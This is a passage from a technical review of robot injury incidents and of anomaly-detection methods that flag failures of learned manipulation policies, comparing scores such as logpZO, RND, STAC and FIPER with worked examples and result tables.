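The accident closest to a manipulation failure involved a chess-playing robot at a Moscow tournament in July 2022. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the arm takes one of a seven-year-old boy's pieces and then grabs his finger as he tries to make a move. The grip broke it, and four adults struggled to free him. A chess official quoted by the International Business Times said the boy had moved before the robot finished its turn. The robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident.

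Here the gripper closed on a boy's finger during a task that involved only chess pieces, so a detector could have found an anomaly in the camera image or in the force on the gripper. An alarm before the gripper closed might have prevented the injury. A later alarm could have reduced the time he was trapped, but only if the robot responded by opening its gripper, because an ordinary stop could have left him trapped. The news accounts don't establish whether any of the robot's software was learned.

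Another case may be an undetected malfunction, though the evidence is one side's allegations. Khoury recounts in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* that Wanda Holbrook was inspecting faulty machinery at a Michigan plant when a different robotic machine, also malfunctioning, struck her in the head and killed her. Her widower argued in a lawsuit that the robot should not have been able to reach the area where she was. If that is correct, checking the robot's position against its permitted zone could have caught the failure, perhaps in time to stop the robot.

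### Humanoid robots at public shows

Several injuries in 2025 and 2026 involved humanoid robots. On 1 June 2026, a robot performing at a botanical garden in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. In *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, Kowal (2026) identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree and weighing more than 30 kg, and reports that it was performing a pre-programmed kung-fu routine. The organisers said the boy had no serious injuries and did not need hospital treatment. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, the robot was performing near children without clear barriers, and nobody had established the exact cause of the kick.

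In a worse accident at a science museum in Hubei, a Unitree robot giving a martial-arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). Kowal also mentions a humanoid that hit a child in the face during a dance show in March 2026, without serious injury. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a robot kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements.

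None of these robots was handling objects. Developers often train the programs that keep humanoids balanced, so some of the robots' software may well have been learned, but none of the accounts links an injury to a learned policy. If the robot in Urumqi performed its routine as programmed, the kick counted as a success at the task. A detector that compared its joint movements with those of earlier performances would have detected nothing unusual until the foot hit the boy, whereas a barrier would have kept him out of range.

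### Why the records seldom give a cause

NIOSH said in a statement quoted by Claims Journal that there were no standard codes for robot injuries and that injury data systems lacked details of how the injuries happened. *Accident Search Results*, from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, gives one-line summaries such as "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm". A search for "robot" also returns a death from natural causes, which is why Layne had to check each case by hand.

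Longer records don't help much. Each Ohio claim included a description of one to three sentences. Suresh and colleagues could not tell from these whether the robot was in a cage in 55% of the claims, or whether it had power in a third of them. Descriptions that short would almost never reveal that a robot had lost its grip two seconds before it hit someone. Many events also go unreported. The malfunctions reported in the surgical database amount to 0.46% of operations, whereas hospitals' own studies found an average of 3%.

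Learned manipulation is also too new to be well represented in most of these datasets. Layne's data end in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the severe-injury reports in 2022. Incident databases are more current, but they depend heavily on news coverage, and a robot filmed kicking someone at a public show is more likely to make the news than one that scalds someone in their kitchen.

None of the accidents described here has a documented link to a learned manipulation policy. That is weak evidence of safety without a count of the hours such robots have worked near people. A short record without injuries also proves little, because when no injuries occur in *N* hours, the usual 95% upper limit on the injury rate is about 3/*N* per hour. A robot with no injuries in 3,000 hours could therefore still injure someone once every 1,000 hours on average, or about once a year if it works three hours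 a day.

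## Treating failure as a departure from normal

In anomaly detection, engineers train a program on successful runs, and the program raises an alarm when a new run departs from them. The engineers don't need to list everything that could go wrong. A designer who tried to write such a list for a chess robot might not have thought of a child's finger on the square where a piece should be.

### Why not list the failures?

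Xu and colleagues work this way because a detector trained on particular failures may miss other kinds, and because examples of failure are expensive to collect and label. *Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring*, a study of a robot placing a book on a shelf, assumes that nobody can list all the ways a task can fail. Its program learns to predict the motion that a camera should record during a successful run, and the anomaly score measures how much the observed motion differs from the prediction.

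To show how much effort collecting data can take, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, who needed about 2,000 attempts by a real robot to train a classifier that identifies ways of failing. This took only about two hours, or 3.6 seconds per attempt, because the robot could reset the scene by itself. If a person had to spend two minutes mopping up tea and fetching another mug after each attempt, 2,000 attempts would take about 67 hours, and the data might have to be collected again for a new task.

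People have already recorded successful runs to train the policy, which saves some data collection. But Xu and colleagues also need successful rollouts by the finished policy to set the alarm threshold, and somebody has to judge which rollouts succeeded. Where failures are easy to produce, as in simulation, training a detector on them remains a serious alternative.

### Anomaly detection and its neighbours

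Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define anomaly detection as finding samples that deviate from what was defined in advance as normal. Their example is a program that must pick out everything that isn't a hot dog. French and American hot dogs are both normal, while steaks, rice and cats are anomalies. The program doesn't have to tell one kind of hot dog from another or name what it found instead. Similarly, a robot arm may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes count as normal. An alarm doesn't have to identify whether a nut slipped or landed askew.

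The survey divides anomalies by what has changed. In a sensory anomaly, the distribution of inputs, such as camera images, changes but the distribution of their categories does not, as when the camera shows the usual mug from an unusual angle. In a semantic anomaly, the distribution of categories changes because the input belongs to a new one, as when a child's hand appears where the robot expects a mug.

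Robot failures don't fit this division neatly, because whether a failure is a sensory or a semantic anomaly depends on the choice of categories. A nut tilted on its peg is a sensory anomaly if the categories are kinds of object, since it is still a nut. If the categories are success and failure, the tilted nut is a semantic anomaly, and a successful run filmed by a bumped camera is only a sensory one. People near the robot need a detector that separates success from failure, but the detector can use only sensor readings.

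Yang and colleagues group anomaly detection with four related problems under the name "generalized OOD detection". All five involve detecting data that falls outside some definition of normal. The table gives examples for a robot that handles cups.

| Problem | What the program must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Find any departure from normal, sensory or semantic | Flag a cracked cup, or something that isn't a cup |
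| Novelty detection | Find new categories, often as material for further learning | Flag a teapot and save its image for retraining |
| Open-set recognition | Find new categories and still name the known ones | Answer "mug", "glass" or "neither" |
| OOD detection | Usually the same as open-set recognition, but over a wider range of tasks and methods | Do the same for images that contain several objects |
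| Outlier detection | Find odd items in a collection that is available all at once | Find one botched demonstration among 500 |

Xu and colleagues treat failure detection as anomaly detection and describe failed rollouts as out-of-distribution (OOD). This is a little loose by the survey's definitions, because OOD detection normally requires the program to keep classifying normal inputs, which a failure detector doesn't need to do. Roboticists often use the terms interchangeably, and Sinha and colleagues point out that no definition of OOD data is generally agreed on. The survey's convention of counting normal samples as positives can cause more trouble, because a false positive is then an anomaly that passed as normal, which in robotics would be a missed failure.

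The boundaries between the five problems have also shifted. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that uses models trained on images paired with text, mainly CLIP. In that research, open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection, and work on novelty and outlier detection has largely stopped. The definition of OOD has also changed from "unlike the training data", because CLIP learned from so many images that few fit that description. Researchers now call an image OOD if it belongs to none of the categories the user has named.

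Robot policies built on such models raise the same difficulty. In the spill-wiping task of Xu and colleagues, a diffusion policy processed its camera images with a CLIP network, which had almost certainly learned from pictures of green cloth. The policy still failed far more often with the unfamiliar green towel. For a robot, normal therefore has to mean normal for the task as people demonstrated it, however much the underlying model learned from the internet.

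### From single images to whole rollouts

Yang and colleagues deal mainly with point anomalies, which are samples that are unusual on their own. They leave out contextual anomalies, which are unusual only because of when or where they occur, and collective anomalies, which are groups of samples that are unusual together. Miyai and colleagues leave out video. A robot arm produces both contextual and collective anomalies. An empty gripper is normal while the arm moves toward the mug, but it is a contextual anomaly while the arm moves toward the side table. Two hundred consecutive images of a motionless arm are a collective anomaly, even though any one of them would be normal.

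Xu and colleagues therefore define the problem over the whole rollout so far. Let *O*_*t* be the observation at step *t*, made up of image features and the arm's position, and let *A*_*t* be the action chunk that the policy produces from it. The policy takes a new observation every *H′* steps, so the record up to step *t* is

τ_*t* = (*O*_0, *A*_0, *O*_*H′*, *A*_*H′*, …, *O*_*t*, *A*_*t*).

A failure detector is a function *D* that takes this record and outputs 1 for an alarm or 0 for no alarm. The researchers build it from an anomaly score *s* and a threshold η_*t* that changes during the rollout:

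*D*(τ_*t*) = 1 if *s*(*O*_*t*, *A*_*t*) > η_*t*, and 0 otherwise.

*D* may use the whole record, but the score uses at most the two latest observations and the planned movements, and several versions use only one of these. The researchers kept the history short to avoid overfitting, in which a program learns accidental details of its training runs. The stage of the task affects the decision mainly through η_*t*, so a score that is acceptable early in a rollout can trigger an alarm later. Varying η_*t* over time may not be enough to catch a stall or a slow drift, during which each pair of observations looks ordinary. The researchers list the lack of longer history as a limitation.

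### What the method takes for granted

Even if every training example is a success, something that differs from them may not be a failure. Treating every difference as a failure requires several assumptions, and each can be false in a home.

One assumption is that the training examples are successes in the sense that matters to people nearby. If the demonstrators often dripped tea while pouring, a detector trained on their demonstrations will treat dripping as normal. Rollouts that a computer labels as successful can have the same problem. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, some successful rollouts broke rules.

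The examples must also cover the acceptable ways of doing the task. In one test, Xu and colleagues had a person pull the towel out of place after the robot's first fold. They classed this as a difficult but familiar situation, partly because some demonstrations included similar recoveries. Without such examples, a detector could raise an alarm while the robot was correcting the problem.

A detector can catch a failure only if the failure changes the readings that its score uses. A camera may not show a mug slipping between the gripper's fingers, and these detectors used neither sound nor touch. The researchers noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score could miss a nut that lands crooked after the gripper has opened on schedule.

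Finally, future successes have to resemble the ones engineers used to set the threshold. Neither this assumption nor the previous one holds reliably, since experiments have produced successes that look strange and failures that look normal.

### Familiarity and competence

Sinha and colleagues think that roboticists should ask where the robot is competent, and that the familiarity of an input is only part of the answer. They distinguish distribution shift from functional uncertainty, which researchers often conflate. A distribution shift occurs when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Functional uncertainty concerns what they call a particular trained model's domain of competence, meaning the inputs on which its outputs can be trusted.

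The familiarity of a situation doesn't reliably predict whether a policy will succeed. A policy may grasp a mug of an unfamiliar colour well. It may also fail under the conditions it was trained in, because some situations are rare and so had few examples in the training data. A change of setting can also make a familiar object difficult. If the pans in the training images were nearly always in kitchens, the policy may have learned to recognise them partly by the background, and may then fail with an ordinary pan on a sofa.

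How much an anomaly matters also depends on its consequences for the whole robot. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery drone is less likely to crash if it fails to detect an unfamiliar kind of bird far away than if it misses a nearby tree. For a robot arm in a kitchen, a new mug with a tiny handle is much more likely to cause a failed grasp than a new poster on the wall. But a score that measures only how unusual the image is could be higher for the poster, because the poster fills more of the view.

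This objection is particularly strong for household robots. As Sinha and colleagues note, every home differs from the laboratory, down to its pots, pans and clothes. These differences also persist, because the robot works in the same kitchen every day. Standard theory assumes that each test input is drawn independently, but if the light in the kitchen is unusual in one image, it will probably be unusual in the next thousand. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might then raise alarms all day, until someone sets the threshold so high that the detector also misses real failures.

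Competence is much harder to measure, however, because it requires a measure of how well the robot is performing, which imitation learning doesn't supply. Sinha and colleagues themselves call assessing uncertainty about a model's inputs an important but insufficient first step. Yang and colleagues come somewhat closer to Sinha's view with a second definition of OOD detection, which covers any input that a model cannot or should not try to generalise to. They give the example of medical images, where designers may want a model to reject anything unlike its training data.

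Competence describes what people near a robot need better than familiarity does. Unfamiliarity is a proxy for incompetence, but engineers can measure it using only successful runs and then test how well the proxy works on real failures.

### Detectors for a robot that feeds people

Researchers built detectors on this principle before learned policies became common. Much of the early work came from a group at Georgia Tech that used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to bring spoonfuls of food to people's mouths. The robot followed pre-designed movements, so its successful runs varied less than a learned policy's would.

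Park, Erickson and colleagues combined force, sound and motion data in *Multimodal Execution Monitoring for Anomaly Detection During Robot Manipulation* (2016). When the PR2 pushed a microwave door shut, for example, the force rose as the latch made contact, then dropped as the latch sprang into place with a loud click. A click or a drop in force might be normal at one moment and a sign of trouble at another, so the detector had to estimate how far the task had progressed.

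It did this with a hidden Markov model, which represents a task as a series of stages that nobody observes directly. Each stage has its own typical sensor readings, including how they vary together. In this version, the task could only stay in its current stage or move forward. The researchers fitted the model to successful runs. At each step of a new run, the model produced a log-likelihood, which drops when the readings so far fit the model badly. It also produced a probability for each stage, and these probabilities served as the estimate of progress.

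The log-likelihood changes a good deal even during successful runs, so the researchers let the threshold vary with progress. From the successful runs they calculated the average log-likelihood μ and its standard deviation σ, a measure of spread, at each level of progress. The detector raised an alarm when

log-likelihood < μ(progress) − *c* · σ(progress),

where a larger *c* makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 2, and that successful runs average 100 with a standard deviation of 20 early in the task, and 150 with a standard deviation of 25 later. The alarm level is then 60 early on and 100 later. A run at 80 would be unremarkable at first but would trigger an alarm later, whereas a fixed level of 60 would miss it.

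The group tested the detector on ten objects with doors, switches or lids. For each object, they used about 30 successful pushes and 5 to 12 that they had deliberately disrupted, for instance by blocking the mechanism. They then had the robot feed yogurt to six people without disabilities, recording 20 successful and 12 anomalous attempts with each person. To create anomalies, they gave the robot a false position for the mouth or asked the participant to push the spoon or arm, shout "stop", or move so that the robot couldn't feed them. In both pushing and feeding, the varying threshold detected more anomalies than a fixed one at the same false-alarm rate.

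Combining the sensors also worked better than using any one alone. Force alone did fairly well on the pushing tasks but poorly during feeding, possibly because force on the spoon naturally fluctuates inside someone's mouth. Looking for anomalies in general also allows the detector to respond to shouts, which a detector trained only on mechanical failures wouldn't have learned to do. A person who shouts "stop" may have noticed a danger that the robot's other sensors miss. But the researchers staged all the anomalies and trained and tested the detector on the same person or object each time, which made the test easier.

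Park, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested a later version more widely in *A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding*. It detected 12 common anomalies with 83% accuracy among eight people without disabilities. They then tested it in the home of Henry Evans, who has severe quadriplegia and used the system to feed himself. There it detected anomalies with 86% accuracy but identified their causes with 54% accuracy, down from 81% in the earlier test. The figures from his home are rough because he was the only user, but they suggest that detecting an anomaly may carry over to a new home better than identifying its cause.

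The group also changed how it set the threshold. *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016) replaced the averages with a classifier that weighs anomalous observations against normal ones, which implies it was trained on both. Park, Kim and Kemp (2019), in *Multimodal anomaly detection for assistive robots*, compared eight detectors on microwave doors, a toolbox latch, and scooping and feeding yogurt. One detector separated anomalies from normal runs best overall, but on artificial anomalies another version raised the alarm sooner and, when the anomalies were large, was also more accurate. The faster detector could be the safer choice when a robot is holding a spoon at someone's mouth.

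In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) replaced the hidden Markov model with a neural network. The network condenses 17 sensor signals into three numbers, then reconstructs the signals from them. Because it was trained only on successful runs, it should reconstruct unfamiliar patterns badly, so a poor reconstruction gives a high anomaly score. The threshold again depends on the stage of the task, which the detector now infers from the three numbers.

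This test was harder than the one in 2016 because the researchers always tested the detector on a person whose runs they had left out of its training. On 160 anomalous and 192 normal feeding runs, the network reached an AUROC of 0.871. With only four hand-designed features, it reached 0.856, while a hidden Markov model using the same four reached 0.812. Even at 0.871, the network rated the normal run as more anomalous in about one in eight pairs of a normal and an anomalous run.

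Detectors for learned policies still use much of this design. Xu and colleagues also train on successful runs, compute a single score at each moment and compare it with a threshold that changes during the run. Their inputs are image features and planned movements instead of force and sound. Their threshold depends on elapsed time instead of estimated progress, so the detector may compare a slow but successful run with the wrong stage of the task. Their suggested improvements include adding sound and touch, which the feeding robot's detectors already used.

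## Measuring how unusual the robot's situation is

Raw camera images contain too many pixels to compare usefully, so most anomaly scores for learned policies use an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Xu and colleagues looked for scores that are quick to compute and clearly separate successes from failures. Several very different methods can produce such a score, and a failure that raises one score far above its threshold may leave another unchanged.

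### Probability

A density score estimates how often successful rollouts produce observations like the current one. Xu and colleagues' score, logpZO, uses flow matching to turn observations into noise. Flow-matching policies use the same technique to turn noise into movements.

Training uses the same straight-line method as for those policies, but the line runs from an observation *O* in a successful demonstration to a list *Z* of random numbers of the same length:

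*O*[*s*] = *O* + *s*·(*Z* − *O*), with *s* running from 0 to 1.

A network *f* learns the direction along the line, so that *f*(*O*[*s*], *s*) ≈ *Z* − *O*. During a rollout, the detector starts from the new observation and takes one step in the direction the network gives for the start of the line:

*Z* = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0), and the score is ‖*Z*‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of *Z*. The noise follows a bell curve around zero, with a density proportional to exp(−‖*Z*‖²/2), so a large score means an improbable result.

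Suppose an observation consisted of only two numbers, the gripper's height and the width of its opening, both rescaled. The values here are invented. In the demonstrations, the gripper is often near (2, 1) at this stage. For a new observation of exactly (2, 1), the network outputs (−1.8, −1.2). Adding the output to the observation gives *Z* = (0.2, −0.2), and the score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. In another rollout, the observation is (5, −2), far from anything in the demonstrations, and the network outputs (−2, 0.5). This gives *Z* = (3, −1.5), and the score is 9 + 2.25 = 11.25. With a threshold of 4, only the second observation would raise an alarm.

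The scores differ because of how the network learns. Training pairs observations with noise at random, so *O* doesn't help predict its *Z*. The prediction with the smallest average error is the mean of the noise, which is zero, so the network learns to output roughly −*O* for familiar observations. Adding that output to *O* gives nearly zero. The network hasn't been trained to cancel unfamiliar observations, so for those the sum is further from zero. Xu and colleagues describe the result for a familiar observation as close to a random noise sample. That would be true if the detector followed the learned path in many small steps, but a single step should land nearer to zero.

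logpZO can miss an unfamiliar observation, because the score stays low if the network happens to cancel that observation correctly. And because logpZO uses only observations, a bad plan does not affect the score until the arm has moved far enough to change what the sensors record.

Xu and colleagues also tried a more direct score, logpO, which estimates the probability of the observation itself. Computing it requires tracking how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the observation along the whole path. This is hard to estimate when observations are long, as in the spill-wiping task, where each one contained 6,732 numbers.

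*RC-NF* (2026) describes a newer density detector for VLAs, whose score is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability. In one test, the robot had to put a blue ball in an open drawer. The score rose when the experimenters moved the ball onto the table by hand, so the test provides little evidence about whether the detector would catch slower or less visible slips.

### Distance

A simpler approach is to measure how far an observation lies from familiar ones. One widely used baseline first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the demonstrations' embeddings vary most. K-means then sorts the shortened embeddings into groups; Xu and colleagues used 64. The score is the straight-line distance from the new observation to the nearest group's centre.

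This score rises for almost any change, harmful or not. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested it on five tasks after changing details such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of a chair. On average, it raised an alarm in 76% of the successful rollouts.

Straight-line distance also treats every difference as equally important. The Mahalanobis distance instead compares each difference with how much successful runs normally vary. If *x* is the new list of numbers, μ the average over successful runs, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

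(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ).

When the numbers vary independently, this means dividing each difference by that number's standard deviation, squaring the result and adding up the squares. Suppose that in successful runs, a mug's position has a standard deviation of 10 cm and its tilt has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A mug 10 cm from its average position adds 1 to the score, while a mug 10 degrees from its average tilt adds 25.

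*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to the internal features that a VLA computes just before it outputs its movements. Each movement in the action chunk has its own set of features, and the detector keeps a separate average and covariance for each position in the chunk. It takes the largest distance as its score. Flow-matching VLAs start from random noise, which would make the features vary even for the same image, so the detector always uses the same noise. Preparing the averages took about an hour of processing on one task and requires access to the data used to train the policy for that task.

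A single average and covariance describe one cluster of points. If half the successful runs go left around an obstacle and half go right, the features may form two clusters. The point midway between them would then count as the most normal, even though no successful run produced features there.

A score that compares the new observation with many stored ones avoids this. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarity *k* that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 with distance. With only one stored observation, the score would be 1 − *k*²/(1 + λ), where λ is a small constant. This is almost 0 near the stored observation and almost 1 far from it. The full formula extends the score to up to about 10,000 stored observations and accounts for overlap between them. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction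 and the arm's position can also show which input is unfamiliar. The researchers tested the scores mainly for deciding when a policy should request more demonstrations or hand over to a stronger policy, rather than for stopping an arm partway through a task.

All distances depend on the embedding. Keller and colleagues warn of feature collapse, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same embedding as familiar ones. If a network trained to recognise mugs gives a level mug and a tilting one almost the same embedding, no distance calculated from those embeddings can distinguish them.

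### Copying a random network

Random network distillation, or RND, requires two neural networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on data from successful runs. The anomaly score is the squared difference between their outputs:

score = ‖target(*x*) − predictor(*x*)‖².

The target's outputs have no meaning and are useful only because the predictor can match them well on inputs like those it was trained on and tends to match them badly on others.

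The input *x* differs between methods. Xu and colleagues give both networks the observation and the planned movements, so a familiar image combined with a strange movement can produce a high score. Römer and colleagues give the networks only the policy's embedding of the observation. Reusing the policy's image network lets them train on only 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

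RND doesn't estimate a probability, and it fails if the predictor also copies the target well on anomalies. Its performance also depends on design choices such as network size. In simulation, Xu and colleagues used a predictor a quarter the size of the policy and trained it for 200 passes through the data. On real robots, they had to make it as large as the policy and train it for 2,000 passes.

### Reconstruction error

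Reconstruction error, which the feeding robot's neural network used as its score, also works with images or embeddings. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) includes it among several scores for a two-armed robot. An autoencoder trained only on normal states reconstructs the current state *s* as *ŝ*, and the score is the squared error ‖*s* − *ŝ*‖².

Averaging the error over a whole image can hide a small but dangerous anomaly. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and a fingertip between the gripper's fingers covers 50 of them. If the autoencoder gets each of those 50 pixels wrong by 0.5, the average squared error is 50 × 0.25 / 10,000 = 0.00125. If someone dims the lights and every pixel is wrong by 0.05, the error is 0.0025, twice as high. An autoencoder can also miss an anomaly because it accurately rebuilds things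 it never saw in training.

Reconstructing planned movements instead of images doesn't necessarily help. Agia tested this on a simulated task in which two mobile arms close a box. The score correctly classified 96% of successes but only 37% of failures.

### Disagreement between plans

A policy's plans contain information that its observations don't. Most policies execute only part of each action chunk, so successive chunks overlap. If a policy plans 16 movements and executes 8, it plans the other 8 again in the next cycle. When the two versions differ, the policy has changed its plan.

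Comparing one chunk with the next would cause false alarms with a generative policy, because it may choose the left route around an obstacle in one sample and the right route in the next without anything being wrong. STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency, therefore compares whole distributions. At each cycle, the computer draws many chunks from the policy, for example 256. It then calculates a statistical distance *D* between the overlapping movements in the old batch and those in the new one. If half of each batch goes left and half right, the distance is close to zero. If the old batch all goes left and the new one all goes right, it is large. The score at any moment is the sum of these distances since the start of the rollout:

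score = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ.

Adding up the distances from each cycle makes mild but persistent jitter visible. If the distance is normally about 0.1 per cycle, a successful rollout of 40 cycles ends at 4, while a jittery one averaging 0.15 ends at 6. But a smooth rollout that lasts 80 cycles at the normal 0.1 per cycle ends at 8. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores detected failed rollouts mainly because these lasted longer, which also made the alarms late. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the Square task, STAC raised alarms after 352 steps on average, while a successful rollout took only 151. Part of that delay came from STAC's threshold, which stays constant throughout the rollout.

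STAC is good at distinguishing an unusual situation from a failing policy. When Agia altered the size and shape of the box, the policy still closed it in 41% of attempts. Three scores based on embedding distance raised an alarm in all of those successes. STAC raised no alarm in 93% of them and caught 99% of the failures. In tests with a real robot pushing a chair under a table, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes.

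It did much worse on failures in which the policy kept to its plan, catching only 44% of them in simulation. An arm that stalls because each new action chunk keeps it still has consistent plans, and so does an arm that carries a slipping mug along its usual route towards someone's armchair. This is the most serious weakness of scores based on disagreement, because a person nearby is likely to mistake a smooth failure for success.

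Action-chunk entropy, which Römer and colleagues introduced, measures how scattered the plans are at a single moment. The computer again draws a batch of chunks, divides the space around the gripper into small cells, and counts what share *p* of the planned positions falls in each cell. The entropy for one future step is

−Σ *p* · log₂ *p*,

summed over the cells, and the score adds up these values over all the steps in the chunk. Suppose the computer draws eight plans. If all eight put the gripper in the same cell, the entropy is 0. If four go left and four go right, it is 1, and if each plan ends up in a different cell, it is 3. Simple variance could be highest in the left-or-right case, even though both routes are good. Entropy also avoids a false signal that STAC can give when a policy settles on a route. As the plans change from half left and half right to all left, STAC registers a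 change, but the entropy falls. If a policy is consistently wrong, however, its entropy is as low as when it is consistently right.

### Nine scores on six tasks

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, three of which come from families not described above. The table uses the researchers' own names for the scores.

| Score | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | Squared length of the noise estimate |
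| logpO | Observation | How improbable the observation is |
| CFM | Observation | How much the learned path from observation to noise bends |
| NatPN | Observation | Uncertainty about which of 64 groups the observation belongs to |
| DER | Observation and planned movements | Uncertainty about which movements to expect |
| RND | Observation and planned movements | Error in copying a random network |
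| PCA-kmeans | Observation | Distance to the nearest of 64 centres |
| SPARC | Planned movements | Roughness of the planned motion |
| STAC | 256 sampled plans per step | Change between successive plans |

The comparison covered the simulated tasks Square, Can, Transport and Toolhang, with normal and raised cameras, and two real-robot tasks, towel folding and spill wiping. The best score for each task and condition averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and about 74% on the real robots.

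These averages overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the experimenters picked the best score for each task after seeing the results. Someone installing a detector in a home would have to pick a score beforehand, without failures to test it on. Picking the best result also lets chance raise the averages, especially on the real robots, where each test had only 20 to 50 rollouts. Suppose eight scores all had a true balanced accuracy of 70%, and their measured results had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the eight would average about 76%. In the actual experiments, the scores were tested on the same rollouts, so their errors were probably related and the effect smaller.

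The logpZO score was the most consistent, though no score came first in every comparison. The simulations produced 16 comparisons, one for each combination of task, camera position and accuracy measure. logpZO was among the top three in 11 and came first in nine or ten (the paper gives both numbers). RND was among the top three in 10 but came first in only two. STAC came first in four and PCA-kmeans in none. On the real robots, logpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons.

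logpZO is also faster than STAC. On one graphics processor, it took 0.04 seconds per step on Square and 0.033 on Transport, while STAC took 1.45 seconds on both because it had to generate 256 plans. An arm that takes new images every 0.4 seconds would begin three more action chunks before STAC had scored the first. Xu and colleagues considered STAC too slow for their real robots and left it out of those tests.

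The learned scores often rose at sensible moments. On Square, logpZO jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper, and on Transport it jumped when the arms dropped the hammer. These rises may not have come entirely from the images, since the learned scores sometimes depended more on whether the gripper was open. When a nut slips out, the gripper's fingers close further, so the gripper reading changes and could raise the score even if the images contribute nothing. The reading would not change if a mug tilted while the fingers stayed in place.

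### Combining two scores

Because observation scores and plan scores miss different failures, researchers have combined them. The FIPER detector, by Römer and colleagues, separately sums RND scores and action-chunk entropy over a short window of recent steps, and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. A new tablecloth may make the observations unusual, but FIPER raises no alarm if the entropy total stays below its threshold.

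The table gives the balanced accuracy of FIPER, of its two components and of three rivals. The first three tasks are simulated.

| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | STAC | RND on embeddings | Action-chunk entropy | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
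| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER has the best average, but in simulation it never beat every other method, and entropy alone did about as well as the combination. Its lead comes from the two tasks on real robots, which had only 20 test rollouts each.

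On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successes. Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score was too high. With the same kind of threshold, that version caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successes. With a less sensitive threshold, it caught 93% of failures and raised false alarms in 57% of successes, and its alarms came after 20% of the maximum rollout length instead of 30%. They suggest that the either-or version may suit situations where a failure could directly endanger people. But someone whose robot stopped in more than half of its successful attempts might well switch the detector off.

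VLA-FAIL uses the either-or rule from the start. It combines the Mahalanobis distance described above with a cheap relative of STAC called action chunk consistency. Instead of sampling many plans, it compares the single chunk that the policy has just produced with the unexecuted part of the previous one. For each of the three coordinates of the gripper's position, it calculates

average difference between old and new plan ÷ range of the planned motion,

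and then averages the three results. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at heights of 10, 12 and 14 cm and the new one at 11, 13 and 15 cm. The average difference is 1 cm and the range is 4 cm, which gives 0.25. If the new plan covered a range of only 1 cm, the same difference would give 1, because an error of 1 cm is more serious in a slow, precise movement.

A policy may replan once for good reasons, so the detector smooths the disagreement score. Each new score is 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest measurement. If disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes seven cycles to pass 0.5, or 2.8 seconds if new images arrive every 0.4 seconds. That could be too late for a slipping mug. The distance score needs no smoothing and can react sooner.

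Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, using about 80 rollouts per policy. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures caught, and an area of 1 is perfect. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of rollouts that failed, unlike with AUROC, so results from tasks with different failure rates aren't directly comparable.

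Chunk consistency alone had a larger area than its combination with the distance score in five of the twelve pairings of task and VLA, tied in three, and had a smaller area in four. Adding the distance score cut the area from 0.99 to 0.74 in a kitchen task with π0.5, but raised it from 0.83 to 0.91 in a drawer task with X-VLA. Adding the distance score can also trigger the alarm earlier. On LIBERO-Plus, a large simulated benchmark, it improved a measure that rewards early and correct alarms from 0.27 to 0.18 for X-VLA (lower is better), but made no real difference for π0.5.

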